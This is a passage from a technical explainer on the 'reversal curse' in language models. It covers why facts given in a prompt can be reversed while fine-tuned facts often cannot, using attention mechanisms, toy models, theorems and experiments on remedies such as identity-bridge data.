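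The design of the experiment may account for some of this failure. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because many facts appeared more than once and longer prompts seemed to cause interference. If the one sentence about a category appeared in a single document, the prompt would lack it seven times in eight, and the model could not then infer the answer.

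Prompting had been nearly perfect on the celebrity dataset, but when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense and put the whole dataset in the prompt, performance dropped significantly. They conjecture that a model has trouble using a long prompt when it has no prior sense of what the words mean, though they describe this as a preliminary finding. It fits earlier work by Lampinen and others, which, according to a caption on the science news site EurekAlert!, showed that people and models both reason more accurately about realistic situations than arbitrary ones. Model size matters too. A smaller Gemini model did worse on syllogisms with the data in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning.

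Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested models on a structure that the prompt never described, whereas celebrity facts and syllogisms state their premises outright. They assigned common, unrelated words to the squares of a grid and generated a long sequence of words by moving at random from one square to a neighboring one. A model that processes enough of this sequence can learn which words are neighbors. Earlier work had found that a model's activations come to mirror the grid, with neighboring words getting similar activations. Lepori and colleagues reproduced this in four models with public weights, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo 2.

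They then checked whether the models could use the grid. The models reliably produced a valid next word when the sequence began their own reply and they only had to continue it. They struggled when the same sequence was in the user's message and they had to answer with the next word. The models' activations mirrored the grid about equally well in both cases, so in the second case they had encoded the structure but struggled to use it.

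In a harder task, the prompt also gave examples of a rule that maps one word to another, such as "the word two squares down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The four models' best scores were about 40% on a four-by-four grid. For the rule "one square down", picking a random neighbor would score about 33%. When the researchers instead wrote out the coordinates of each word, some models scored above 75%, so working out the rule from examples was not the main obstacle.

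Models that reason before answering did better, but not reliably. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller version of each. Some could apply the simpler rules when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly once the prompt described the grid explicitly. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

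A Stanford study of human learning, which McClelland helped run, supports this too. McClelland also took part in the Gemini comparison. The study gave people and language models the same new material, and the people who did best organized it into a more efficient form on their own. Models given the material in the prompt matched the people who had not done so, but they could use a more efficient organization when the researchers supplied it.

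These findings show that models can use prompted information flexibly when a sentence states the fact they need, but do so much less dependably when the prompt only implies that fact through a pattern spread over hundreds of words.

Prompting does not always beat fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on learning artificial languages, whose strings follow exact formal rules. Fine-tuned models did better on new strings of the kind they had trained on, and the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind. Results with prompting varied widely between models and depended on which tokens made up the language. These findings do not conflict with the results on reversal, because learning a rule from many examples is a different problem from drawing a conclusion from a stated fact. They suggest that the advantage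 of prompting is specific to certain kinds of inference.

### What would make the comparison unfair

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that earlier studies had compared prompting and fine-tuning in models of different sizes, so a difference between the models could easily be mistaken for a difference between the methods. Once they matched the sizes, the two methods generalized about equally well on their tasks, which did not involve learning new facts. Lampinen's comparison avoids the mismatch by using Gemini 1.5 Flash for both methods.

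A fair comparison also has to give both models the same amount of information. Berglund's prompts had one fact each, while the fine-tuned models had learned 90, which favors prompting. Sampling one document in eight for the prompt favors fine-tuning, because the prompted model has less information. Nonsense words probably favor fine-tuning too. Lampinen and colleagues note that repeated training may make these words more familiar, in which case their results understate the gap between prompting and plain fine-tuning.

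Listing the possible answers in the question would blur the distinction, because a model could then work forward from each name, as Lin's fine-tuned models may have done. Letting only one of the two models write out its reasoning would be just as misleading. Lampinen's forced choice avoids both problems, but it is vulnerable to the bias toward practiced names that ruined the celebrity score.

Bad fine-tuning can also create a gap. Training on a narrow set of documents may damage a model's general ability to answer questions, which would look like a failure of inference. To avoid this, the documents about the hierarchy included questions and answers, and Chaudhry and colleagues mixed their new facts with the data that had originally taught Gemini to follow instructions and reason. How the documents are divided matters too. Lampinen and colleagues found that training on each sentence separately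 helped when the data included generated inferences, possibly because a model learns little from a sentence that the preceding ones have already made predictable. Without those inferences, splitting sometimes hurt, so for the hierarchy they kept the documents whole in the plain fine-tuning condition so that this condition would perform as well as possible.

The size of the gap also depends on the scoring method. On the hierarchy, Chaudhry and colleagues asked the model to list every correct answer to a question, which is much harder than choosing one of a few options. Plain fine-tuning did poorly on this, even with augmented data. They strengthened these baselines with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers during training, and scores rose considerably. The prompted model still kept a clear lead on strict reversals, but on syllogisms the model trained to reason before answering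 roughly matched it.

Both of these controlled studies used only Gemini models. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, but they expect the pattern to hold in other models because other groups had already found failure after fine-tuning and success in the prompt in several different models.

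## Why can a model read a prompted fact in either direction?

A prompted fact is still in the context when the model reaches the question, and the model's mechanism for looking up earlier text can start from either half of the sentence. The architecture allows this but doesn't guarantee it, because a model has to learn the lookup in each direction. Ordinary training seems to strengthen one direction more than the other.

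### Attention as a lookup

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds to that vector. By the middle layers, the vector for "Time" in the title of Barrington's film can also hold information about the words before it.

Attention brings that information in. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every token's current vector. The query encodes what the token needs, the key encodes what other tokens can match it by, and the value encodes the content that a match will copy. To update token *i*, the head compares its query with the key of each token *j*, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions:

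weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) / Σ exp(*qᵢ* · *kₘ* / √*d*), summing over all *m* ≤ *i*

information added at *i* = Σ weight(*i*, *j*) × *vⱼ*, summing over all *j* ≤ *i*

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector. If one key matches far better than the rest, the blend is almost a copy of that key's value.

The condition that *m* and *j* cannot exceed *i* is the causal mask. It hides later text, because otherwise the network could read the token it is being trained to predict. The mask also applies when people use the model, so a token's vector never contains information from the text that follows it.

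### Tracing a reverse question

Suppose the prompt is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'. Who is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'?" The simplest way for a transformer to answer takes two steps:

1. As the model processes the fact, a head copies information about "Daphne Barrington" into the vectors for the film title. The mask allows this because the name comes first.
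2. When the title appears again in the question, its query matches the keys of the first occurrence, and a head copies out the information stored there. Later heads pass it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

The mask does prevent the more obvious method, searching for a name marked as belonging to this film. The film comes after the name in the prompt, so the name's vectors cannot contain that mark.

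Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied prompts like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. Their results support this account, except that the model stores a pointer to "Ann" at the word "pie" and must then follow it to find the name.

To show this, the researchers replaced the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from a second prompt, whose answer did not appear in the first. If those activations had held the answer itself, the model should have output it, but it did not. When the researchers made the same swap one layer later, the model did output the second prompt's answer, so it had retrieved the answer by that layer.

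They also blocked attention from the question's word ("pie") to the same word in the fact and to the token right after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6% on questions that asked for the earlier word. Blocking attention to the other words in the fact had no effect. For questions that asked for a later word, such as "What does Ann love?", accuracy stayed at 90% even when they blocked attention in every layer from the question's word to every person and object in the facts. The reverse question therefore depends on an extra lookup that the forward question does not need.

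Models also use position. They can work out that "pie" was in the second clause and fetch the name from there. In lists of 20 facts, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior, and pointers and word matching mattered more. Position could be enough for a prompt with a single fact, like Berglund's, but not for Lampinen's prompts with dozens of celebrities. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler between the facts, the positional signal nearly vanished for every fact in the first half of the list except the first, and word matching weakened too. They suggest that this may be why models often miss what is in the middle of long prompts.

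### Forward questions and induction heads

A model can answer "Who is Daphne Barrington?" by repeating the sentence in its prompt that states the fact. If the answer begins with "Daphne Barrington is", the model only has to copy the rest of that sentence.

Induction heads do this kind of copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. If the context contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, the head attends to B and makes it more likely as the next token.

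The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, copies some information about each token into the next one, so the first B contains information about A. The induction head then attends to a token that contains information about the current one. One layer is not enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the first B and the second A initially have no information in common.

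The same previous-token head can also support copying in reverse. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, call the second half of that circuit an anti-induction head. In both cases, the word in the question attends to B in the fact, but the key and the value trade roles:

| | Forward: the question has A and needs B | Reverse: the question has B and needs A |
|---|---|---|
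| Where the question's word attends | B in the fact | B in the fact |
| What makes the match | The trace of A stored at B | The word B itself |
| What the head copies | The word B itself | The trace of A stored at B |

Real names and titles usually span several tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy words or phrases as units, alongside heads that copy token by token. When they disabled the token-by-token heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

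The evidence for induction heads is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling induction heads greatly reduced this advantage. In larger models, their evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning is correlational. For example, the heads form early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improves. For reverse questions in large models, the interventions by Gur-Arieh and colleagues are more direct evidence.

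### Why the causal mask does no harm here

The question comes after the entire fact, so its tokens can attend to both the name and the film title. The causal mask only means that the model can store the link between them at the film title, which comes second, but not at the name.

When the fact is in the weights, the prompt has no earlier film title for the question's title to match.

### Both directions are possible, but training favors one

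The two circuits are nearly mirror images, and Veitsman and colleagues proved that neither direction is harder to express in a formal model of transformers. In their tests, however, every language model was better at finding the character to the right of a given character than the one to its left. They tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion weights on strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits. The gap remained for every model even when the prompt contained only worked examples and never used the words "left" and "right".

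The gap between forward and backward copying appears to come from training. Veitsman and colleagues found that disabling induction heads ruined forward copying but barely affected backward copying, and that disabling anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. They suggest that pretraining strengthens induction heads more because copying forward is useful more often in ordinary text. After they fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights on each task, the gap largely disappeared, even on strings longer than any in the fine-tuning data.

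The asymmetry can affect ordinary work. Llama 3 models could list a series of software changes in the given order almost perfectly, but were less accurate in reverse. The asymmetry doesn't contradict the nearly perfect reversals of prompted celebrity facts, where the model has to find a name linked to a description rather than the character next to another one.

### Putting past text back into the prompt

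In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch and measured how much better the models performed with a training document in the prompt.

Their reversal task had 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, such as "dax are fiercer than fep" and "fep are meeker than dax". The models trained on all 20,000 forward facts and 19,800 of the reversed ones, and were tested on the other 200. One training document in eight stated a fact in both directions, so the models could also learn to reverse a fact within a single text.

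The models could recall the forward version of the 200 test facts, and they could reverse a fact that was in the context. But they scored close to zero on the 200 reversals when the fact was not in context. This failure is more serious than the one Berglund found, because these models had practiced on 19,800 reversible pairs.

A second task used 4,096 codebooks, each of which translated 40 input symbols into output symbols. For some codebooks, the models saw the full definition in training, but certain pairs never appeared in an encoding exercise. The models could recite the definitions, and they could use those pairs when the definition was in the context. When it wasn't, they again scored close to zero on messages that consisted only of those pairs.

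The researchers then trained other models with the oracle retrieval system, which mixed some irrelevant documents with the relevant ones. These models did very well on both tests. To rule out simpler explanations, the researchers also tried retrieving only irrelevant documents and training the model without retrieval on much larger batches of text, but neither helped.

This success depended on the documents that stated both directions of a fact. When the researchers removed them, the model with retrieval scored only about 12% on the reversals. After a similar change to the codebook data, it scored about 6%. These models had relevant documents in context throughout training but did not learn to use them fully. An attention head can copy a name from a retrieved sentence only after training has set its weights to do so.

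Retrieval also helped less on richer tasks. The researchers enlarged the invented animal hierarchy from their Gemini study to 1,100 categories and gave each question 64 possible answers. When associations hinted at the right answer, as they may have for Gemini, even the models without retrieval did fairly well. With fewer hints, both kinds of model did worse, and retrieval had a clearer but still modest advantage. The advantage was probably modest because this dataset had few documents that taught in-context inference. In simulated mazes, agents had to find objects that they had often passed but had never been given as goals. Retrieval improved their success rate significantly, but they still succeeded much less often than with familiar goals.

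### Rules from weights, examples from context

The idea that transformers generalize differently from their prompt than from their weights predates the reversal curse. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave models items with two features. The first feature, A or B, determined the label, and the second, X or W, was irrelevant. The models saw AX, AW and BW, and then had to label BX.

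A model that has learned the rule will give BX the same label as BW, because both have feature B. A model that compares BX with the examples will be equally likely to choose either label, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW. Small transformers trained from scratch followed the rule completely when they had learned the examples in their weights, but chose the two labels equally often when the examples were in the context.

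Reversal seems to show the opposite pattern, since models use facts more flexibly from context than from weights. But comparing a question with a stored example resembles how attention matches a film title with its earlier occurrence in the prompt. This comparison keeps the whole example available for a new question, though it is poor at finding which feature matters.

The contrast was also weaker in a language model pretrained on web text. Chan and colleagues used color and shape words as features and nonsense words as labels. A model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule from examples in its prompt, while one with 1 billion weights only compared examples. They could not run the corresponding test on the weights, because that would have required controlling the pretraining data. Small transformers learned to follow rules in context once their training data required it.

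Later researchers took up the general idea more than the specific labels. The Gemini study by Lampinen and colleagues, which shares two authors with Chan's, cites Chan's study as earlier evidence that models generalize differently from context and from weights. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) links rule-like behavior to in-context learning instead, and compares learning in the weights to slow, incremental human learning. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) found that transformers fine-tuned on addition relied on similar training cases rather than a general rule, and that models learning from examples in the prompt tended to do the same. Whether a model follows rules or compares examples depends on the task and its training as well as on where the information is, so Chan's result cannot by itself explain the reversal curse.

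## Why would next-token training store only one direction?

When a model trains on "A is B", its loss contains a term for predicting B after A but none for predicting A after B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributed part of the failure to learn the reverse fact to this training objective. Training on one prediction often improves another, but whether that happens here depends on whether the network's weights connect the two. In the simplest mathematical models of a transformer they don't, and the model never learns the reverse fact. Researchers have since found that modest changes to the data or the training settings can connect them.

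### One sentence, term by term

Treat the name as a single unit A and the description as a single unit B. The next-token loss for the sentence "A is B" is then

loss = −log P(A) − log P("is" given A) − log P(B given "A is")

Lowering the last term makes the film more probable after Daphne Barrington's name, which is what a forward question requires. A reverse question requires a high P(A given "B is"), which is not in the loss. The name is a target only in the first term, where no text precedes it, so training makes "Daphne Barrington" a more likely way to begin a document without linking her to the film. This fits what Grosse and colleagues estimated for the sentence that began with Zorald Pfaff's name.

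Probability theory does connect the two directions, through Bayes' rule:

P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) / P(B)

Suppose there are 90 equally likely celebrities, each with a different film. If A is a celebrity and B is their film, P(B given A) is 1, and P(A) and P(B) are both 1/90, so P(A given B) is also 1. A system that kept one consistent distribution over whole sentences would therefore infer the celebrity from the film without being trained in that direction. A language model computes each conditional probability directly from its weights, and next-token training doesn't require these probabilities to agree with Bayes' rule.

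*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this point. A model could predict the tokens of a sentence in any order, such as left to right, right to left, or middle first. If its predictions are consistent, multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the sentence the same probability in every order. A model has the factorization curse if some other order gives a different probability from the order it trained on.

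This is a definition, so it can't show that next-token training must produce the curse. Taken literally, it also covers almost every trained network, since exact equality would be very unlikely. It is useful because it extends the problem beyond reversed sentences. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a database of soccer players in which each name comes before the player's nationality and position. A model could memorize every entry and still name the wrong players when asked for those of a given nationality.

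They also trained models on invented pairs of short token sequences, along with practice questions about some of the pairs in both directions. On new questions, models trained to predict the next token scored 100% forward and 0% backward. Models trained on 10,000 invented biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's style got the same scores.

In a more realistic test, Kitouni and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion weights, on Wikipedia passages. It then correctly answered 21% of forward questions and about 5% of backward ones. Its backward score was also about 5% before fine-tuning, so the passages seem to have added almost nothing in that direction. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier training text stated some of these facts in the backward order.

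### A model small enough to calculate by hand

Consider a vocabulary of eight tokens: four names, a1 to a4, and four descriptions, b1 to b4. The whole model is a table of scores, W, with one row for each input token and one column for each possible next token. The probability of token *v* after token *u* is

P(*v* given *u*) = exp(W[*u*, *v*]) / Σ exp(W[*u*, *w*]), summing over all eight tokens *w*

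All 64 scores start at zero, so every probability is 1/8. The only training text is a1 followed by b1. At each step, gradient descent changes the scores in row a1:

- W[a1, b1] rises by 1 − P(b1 given a1)
- every other score W[a1, *v*] falls by P(*v* given a1)

With a step size of 1, the first step raises the score for b1 by 7/8 and lowers each of the other seven scores in the row by 1/8.

| Training steps | P(b1 given a1) | P(a1 given b1) |
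|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.125 |

The right-hand column never moves because it depends only on row b1, and the loss for "a1 b1" depends only on row a1.

Examples of reversal don't help this model either. Suppose the training text also includes the other three pairs in both orders, so that b2 follows a2 in one document and a2 follows b2 in another. P(a2 given b2) then approaches 1, but row b1 still doesn't change, because the rows share no weights. The transformers that Lampinen and colleagues trained from scratch behaved much like this table, even though their training data included many reversible pairs.

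In real text, something usually follows the description, even if it is just an end-of-document marker. Training would then raise the marker's probability in row b1, and P(a1 given b1) would fall below 1/8.

### When one vector serves for both roles

A different small model learns both directions at once. Give each token a single vector, φ, and score a pair by the dot product of the two vectors:

score of *v* after *u* = φ(*u*) · φ(*v*)

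A dot product has the same value in either order. Training on a1 followed by b1 pulls their vectors together, which also raises the score of a1 after b1. Suppose the two vectors become identical, with length 2, and are at right angles to the other six tokens' vectors. The pair then scores 4 in both directions, and either token scores 0 with any of the other six. If we don't let the model repeat its input, P(b1 given a1) and P(a1 given b1) are both about 0.90.

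Without that exception the model would do badly, because a1 also has a score of 4 with itself. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) point out this problem in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* and report that trained networks usually learn to suppress the repeated token.

A perfectly symmetric model would also learn many false or meaningless statements. It would learn "tall is John" from "John is tall", and it couldn't distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice". A language model needs some asymmetry to handle ordinary sentences, and the table's behavior is partly a result of this.

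A transformer can behave like either small model. Its score is roughly φ(*u*)ᵀ M ψ(*v*), where φ(*u*) is the vector for *u* as an input, ψ(*v*) is the vector for *v* as a possible output, and the matrix M stands for the layers between them. Many transformers use the same vectors for input and output, but swapping *u* and *v* still changes the score unless M is also symmetric. Nothing in the next-token loss favors a symmetric M.

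Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers that did share their input and output vectors. The models had to memorize the links in a large network of chains that all began at one root, and then write out the route when given the far end of a chain. Models that practiced each link in both directions succeeded on chains whose full routes they had never seen. Models that practiced only the links leading away from the root struggled even to write the route back to it, where each step reverses a memorized link. On tiny graphs, by contrast, a one-layer transformer built an orderly map from links in one direction only. The researchers don't know whether the large models lacked such a map or couldn't use it to find the answer.

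In real sentences, a model predicts the film from "Daphne Barrington" and "is the director of" together, while a reverse question might use "was directed by". Shared vectors for names and films aren't enough to answer it unless the model also treats the two phrases as inverses.

Names are also several tokens long. A forward question supplies the whole name, but a reverse question requires the model to produce "Daphne" from the description alone and then continue with "Barrington". Training on text with every token in reverse order doesn't help, because it teaches "Barrington" before "Daphne", while the reverse answer needs the description followed by the name, each in its normal word order. When Kitouni and colleagues added such reversals to the training data, the backward score stayed at 0%.

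### What Zhu and colleagues proved

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, formalized the argument about the table as theorems. Their first model scores *y* after *x* as xᵀΘy. The token vectors are random and fixed, and training changes only the matrix Θ. If each token instead had its own one-hot vector (a single 1 and zeros elsewhere), Θ would be the table W.

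The training data contain every pair in both orders except one, which appears only forward. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with small starting weights and long enough vectors, the loss on the missing reverse fact obeys

reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

The exponent ε can be as small as we like if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, for example, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value could lower the reverse loss by at most 7%. The result also holds if training starts from pretrained weights that make the new facts about as probable as chance.

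They then analyzed a one-layer transformer on three-token sentences made of an entity, an arrow for the relation (pointing left for the reverse relation) and another entity. Many pairs appear in both forms. For a pair that appears in only one, the probability of the trained direction approaches 1, while the probability of the other never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size.

The theorem is correct but covers only a narrow case. Each entity is a single token with its own vector, and the weights start at zero. The model also cannot attend to its current token, so it predicts the third token by attending only to the first, and the arrow has no effect on the answer. The probabilities come from one row of a weight matrix, as in the toy table. A transformer like this cannot learn that one arrow reverses the other, so its failure does not show that a larger network would fail too. *A Theoretical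 Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* includes a similar proof for a one-layer next-token model, for comparison with masked training.

To test larger networks, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in only one. After 3,000 passes through the data, it predicted the trained sentences almost perfectly but did no better than random guessing on the 60 missing reversals. Versions with 12 and 48 layers also failed, as did versions with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens and entities up to three tokens long. Inside the 24-layer model, the scores for the untrained directions were close to zero, as the theory predicts.

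These experiments show that depth alone doesn't remove the failure. But they used small vocabularies and only one relation and its inverse, so they are closer to the toy model than to pretraining on the web.

### The empty block in the weights

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer in which the relation does affect the answer. Given an entity and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", the model has to predict "Bob". It always gives the two input tokens equal attention, so each answer's score is the sum of a contribution from the entity and one from the relation. The vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband", so "wife" subtracts whatever "husband" adds to an answer's score.

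Many sets of weights would fit the forward facts equally well. Ma and colleagues use an earlier theorem about which weights gradient descent leads to when training continues long after the model has fitted the data. In this architecture, it tends toward a matrix with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values). This norm is low when a few simple patterns account for the whole matrix.

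For one married couple, the relevant part of the matrix has four entries:

| Input | Score for Alice | Score for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | *f* | *l* (the forward fact) |
| Bob | *g* (the reverse fact) | *m* |

The nuclear norm of this small table is

√(*f*² + *g*² + *l*² + *m*² + 2|*fm* − *gl*|)

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" forces *l* to be at least 1 but doesn't constrain *f*, *g* or *m*. With *l* = 1 and *f* = *m* = 0, the norm is 1 + |*g*|, which is smallest when *g* is 0. Storing the reverse fact would increase the norm without lowering the loss, so training leaves it out.

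Ma and colleagues proved this for two or more couples, with the relation included. The forward block of the matrix has one positive diagonal entry for each couple. The reverse block, which would link each husband to his wife, contains only zeros, so every wife gets the same score when someone asks for Bob's wife.

### The identity bridge

As a remedy, they propose adding statements that link each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They call this kind of data an identity bridge, a term from earlier work on two-hop questions. The statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which matrix is simplest.

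The new statements force *f* and *m* to be at least 1. With *f*, *l* and *m* all equal to 1, and *g* between 0 and 1, the norm becomes

√(4 + (1 − *g*)²)

This is smallest when *g* is 1. Leaving the reverse entry empty now makes the matrix more complicated, because the other three entries already follow a pattern in which Alice and Bob belong together, and filling in the fourth completes it. This calculation covers one couple and ignores the relation, but Ma and colleagues proved for the full model that the reverse entries become positive and that the correct wife gets the highest score.

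One matrix that they use in the proof shows how the model can then answer all three kinds of question. Each candidate answer gets a score built from three parts:

- 1 if the candidate belongs to the same couple as the person in the question, and 0 otherwise
- +½ if the candidate is the same kind of entity (wife or husband) as that person, and −½ if not
- for the relation "husband", +1 for every husband and −1 for every wife, with the signs reversed for "wife" and no change for "name"

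For "the wife of Bob", Alice scores 1 − ½ + 1 = 1.5. Bob scores 1 + ½ − 1 = 0.5, and every wife other than Alice also scores 0.5. For "the name of Bob", Bob scores 1.5 and Alice scores 0.5. The matrix stores the couple as a unit, and the relation determines which member to return.

Ma and colleagues confirmed the prediction by training the one-layer model on ten pairs. With forward facts alone, the model did no better on the reversals than before training. When they added the identity statements, it got every reversal right, and its trained weights matched the calculated ones.

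The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that entities have one-hot vectors, attention stays fixed, the vectors for the two relations are exact opposites, and the minimization has a single solution. Ma and colleagues defend the assumption of opposite vectors by pointing to word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A pretrained model may have learned something similar for "husband" and "wife", but it doesn't necessarily have an exact opposite for every relation.

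### Testing it on Llama

To test the idea on a real language model, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 1 billion weights. They paired real first names at random to make 100 couples and, for a second task, 100 parent-child pairs. They ran each experiment three times.

The plain identity statements failed. A model trained on "The husband of Alice is Bob", "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" never learned to name Bob's wife. The version that worked reworded the data as three questions with answers:

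1. The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (six copies)
2. The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
3. The name of Bob is? Bob.

The model correctly answered nearly 50% of test questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" and did about as well on the parent-child task. A model trained only on the forward facts stayed at about zero. Ma and colleagues give the success rate as 40% in their ICLR 2026 abstract.

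The rewording turns reversal into a different kind of inference. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same answer to the name question. The training data also give the answer to the wife question for "Alice's husband", and the model has to carry that answer over to "Bob". The plain and reworded data are equivalent in the one-layer theory, but the 1-billion-weight model fails on the plain version, so the theory doesn't fully describe that model.

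The reworded data never state that Bob's wife is Alice, so Ma and colleagues can fairly say that they did not train on the reversed facts. But the statement about the wife of Alice's husband requires the model to predict "Alice" as somebody's wife. This is compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that reversal requires training in which the model has to predict the entity. The plain version also requires the model to predict "Alice", so meeting this requirement is not sufficient.

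The model could also learn the shortcut of copying a name from the question. This correctly completes "The wife of Alice's husband is" but gives "Bob" as the wife of Bob. Within a few updates, the models gave this wrong answer nearly 100% of the time. The rate fell to about 10% during the first 200 updates, then slowly rose again, reaching about 60% with the plain identity statements. Repeating the forward facts six times worked best, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the forward facts should provide most of the training signal.

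Reversal accuracy also fell as names got longer. It reached nearly 100% when single-token numbers replaced the names, but was about 50% with two-token names such as "Sophia" and 10% with three-token names such as "Catalina". Many real names and most descriptions are longer than that. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every update. It was 12% with weight decay at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The headline figure comes from the best setting, so it is an estimate of what the method can do after tuning.

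### A next-token model that does reverse

Kitouni and colleagues call the factorization curse "an inherent failure of the next-token prediction objective". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide a counterexample that needs no identity statements in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. They trained transformers with 206 million weights from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families of ten people. For half the families, the data included all eight relations, such as husband, mother and son. For the other half, they left out every mother and father fact, which the models had to infer from facts about sons and daughters.

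All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Every model trained with weight decay below 1.0 failed the test, but some trained with stronger weight decay inferred the missing parents almost perfectly. Like Ma's theorem, this suggests that pressure toward simpler weights can favor a solution that links the two directions, provided the data give the model a basis for learning the link. The data probably mattered as much as the weight decay, because Zhu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.9 on a single relation and its inverse and got no reversals.

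But strong weight decay did not guarantee success. Models trained with the same data and settings could succeed or fail depending on the random seed. One failing model that Kim and colleagues examined scored below 40%, while guessing among the plausible relatives would be right about a third of the time. None of the theorems predicts which runs will succeed, and nobody has proved a comparable result for a deep network trained on a pretraining corpus that has long names and states many facts in both orders.

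## Is word order the whole cause?

Word order is the best-supported cause of the reversal curse, but order alone doesn't fit some results. If order is the cause, a model trained on "A is B" can't produce A from B because its training never rewarded that prediction. Researchers have proposed three other causes. The model may not have learned that "father of" and "son of" are inverses. It may tend to retrieve facts starting from a name, even when the training sentence started with a description. Or it may represent a person differently when it reads the name than when it predicts it.

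### Does the model know the inverse relation?

To get from "A is the father of B" to "B is the son of A", a model has to convert "father of" to its inverse, "son of", and retrieve the fact starting from B. Most reversal tests require both steps, so a failure could come from either.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* tried to separate the two by training small transformers from scratch on text about groups of three invented people. In each group, two people had an inverse relation (father and son, husband and wife, or uncle and niece), two had a symmetric relation such as friendship, and everyone had a job. For most groups, the text stated each relation in both directions. For 500 test groups, it stated each relation in only one direction, always with the same person first, as in "A is the father of B" or "A serves as B's father".

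The researchers then asked two kinds of question about the test groups:

- "Who is the son of A?" keeps the training order, because the answer is B, but the model has to infer the inverse relation.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the relation word from the training text but reverses the order.

With 2,000 other groups in the training data, models correctly answered more than 95% of the questions that kept the order. Accuracy peaked at about 50% on questions that reversed it. Job facts appeared in both orders in training, and models recalled them almost equally well in either direction. The researchers conclude that word order, not missing knowledge of inverses, is the main cause of reversal failures.

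The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks because, by design, A came before only one other person in the relationship sentences. A model could therefore answer "Who is the son of A?" by naming whoever usually follows A, without using the relation. The same models scored near zero when they had to apply the rule to new people in the prompt, as in "A is the father of B. B is the son of". Models trained on 10,000 groups reached 95% on that test.

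The questions that reverse the order are better evidence, because they need no inverse relation and the models still did poorly on them. The 50% may even overstate the models' ability, because the researchers shuffled the sentences in each paragraph. "B is the friend of C" sometimes came before "A is the father of B", which gave the models some practice at predicting A after B.

Models don't learn inverses automatically, though. With 10,000 groups but only one version of each paragraph, accuracy on new people was 13.5%, compared with 95% with ten versions. When the researchers continued training a small pretrained GPT-2, its accuracy started at 6%, was still below 40% after 30,000 groups, and reached 99% after 50,000. A model that has seldom seen a relation and its inverse together could therefore fail to reverse a fact even if word order were no obstacle.

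### Diffusion models

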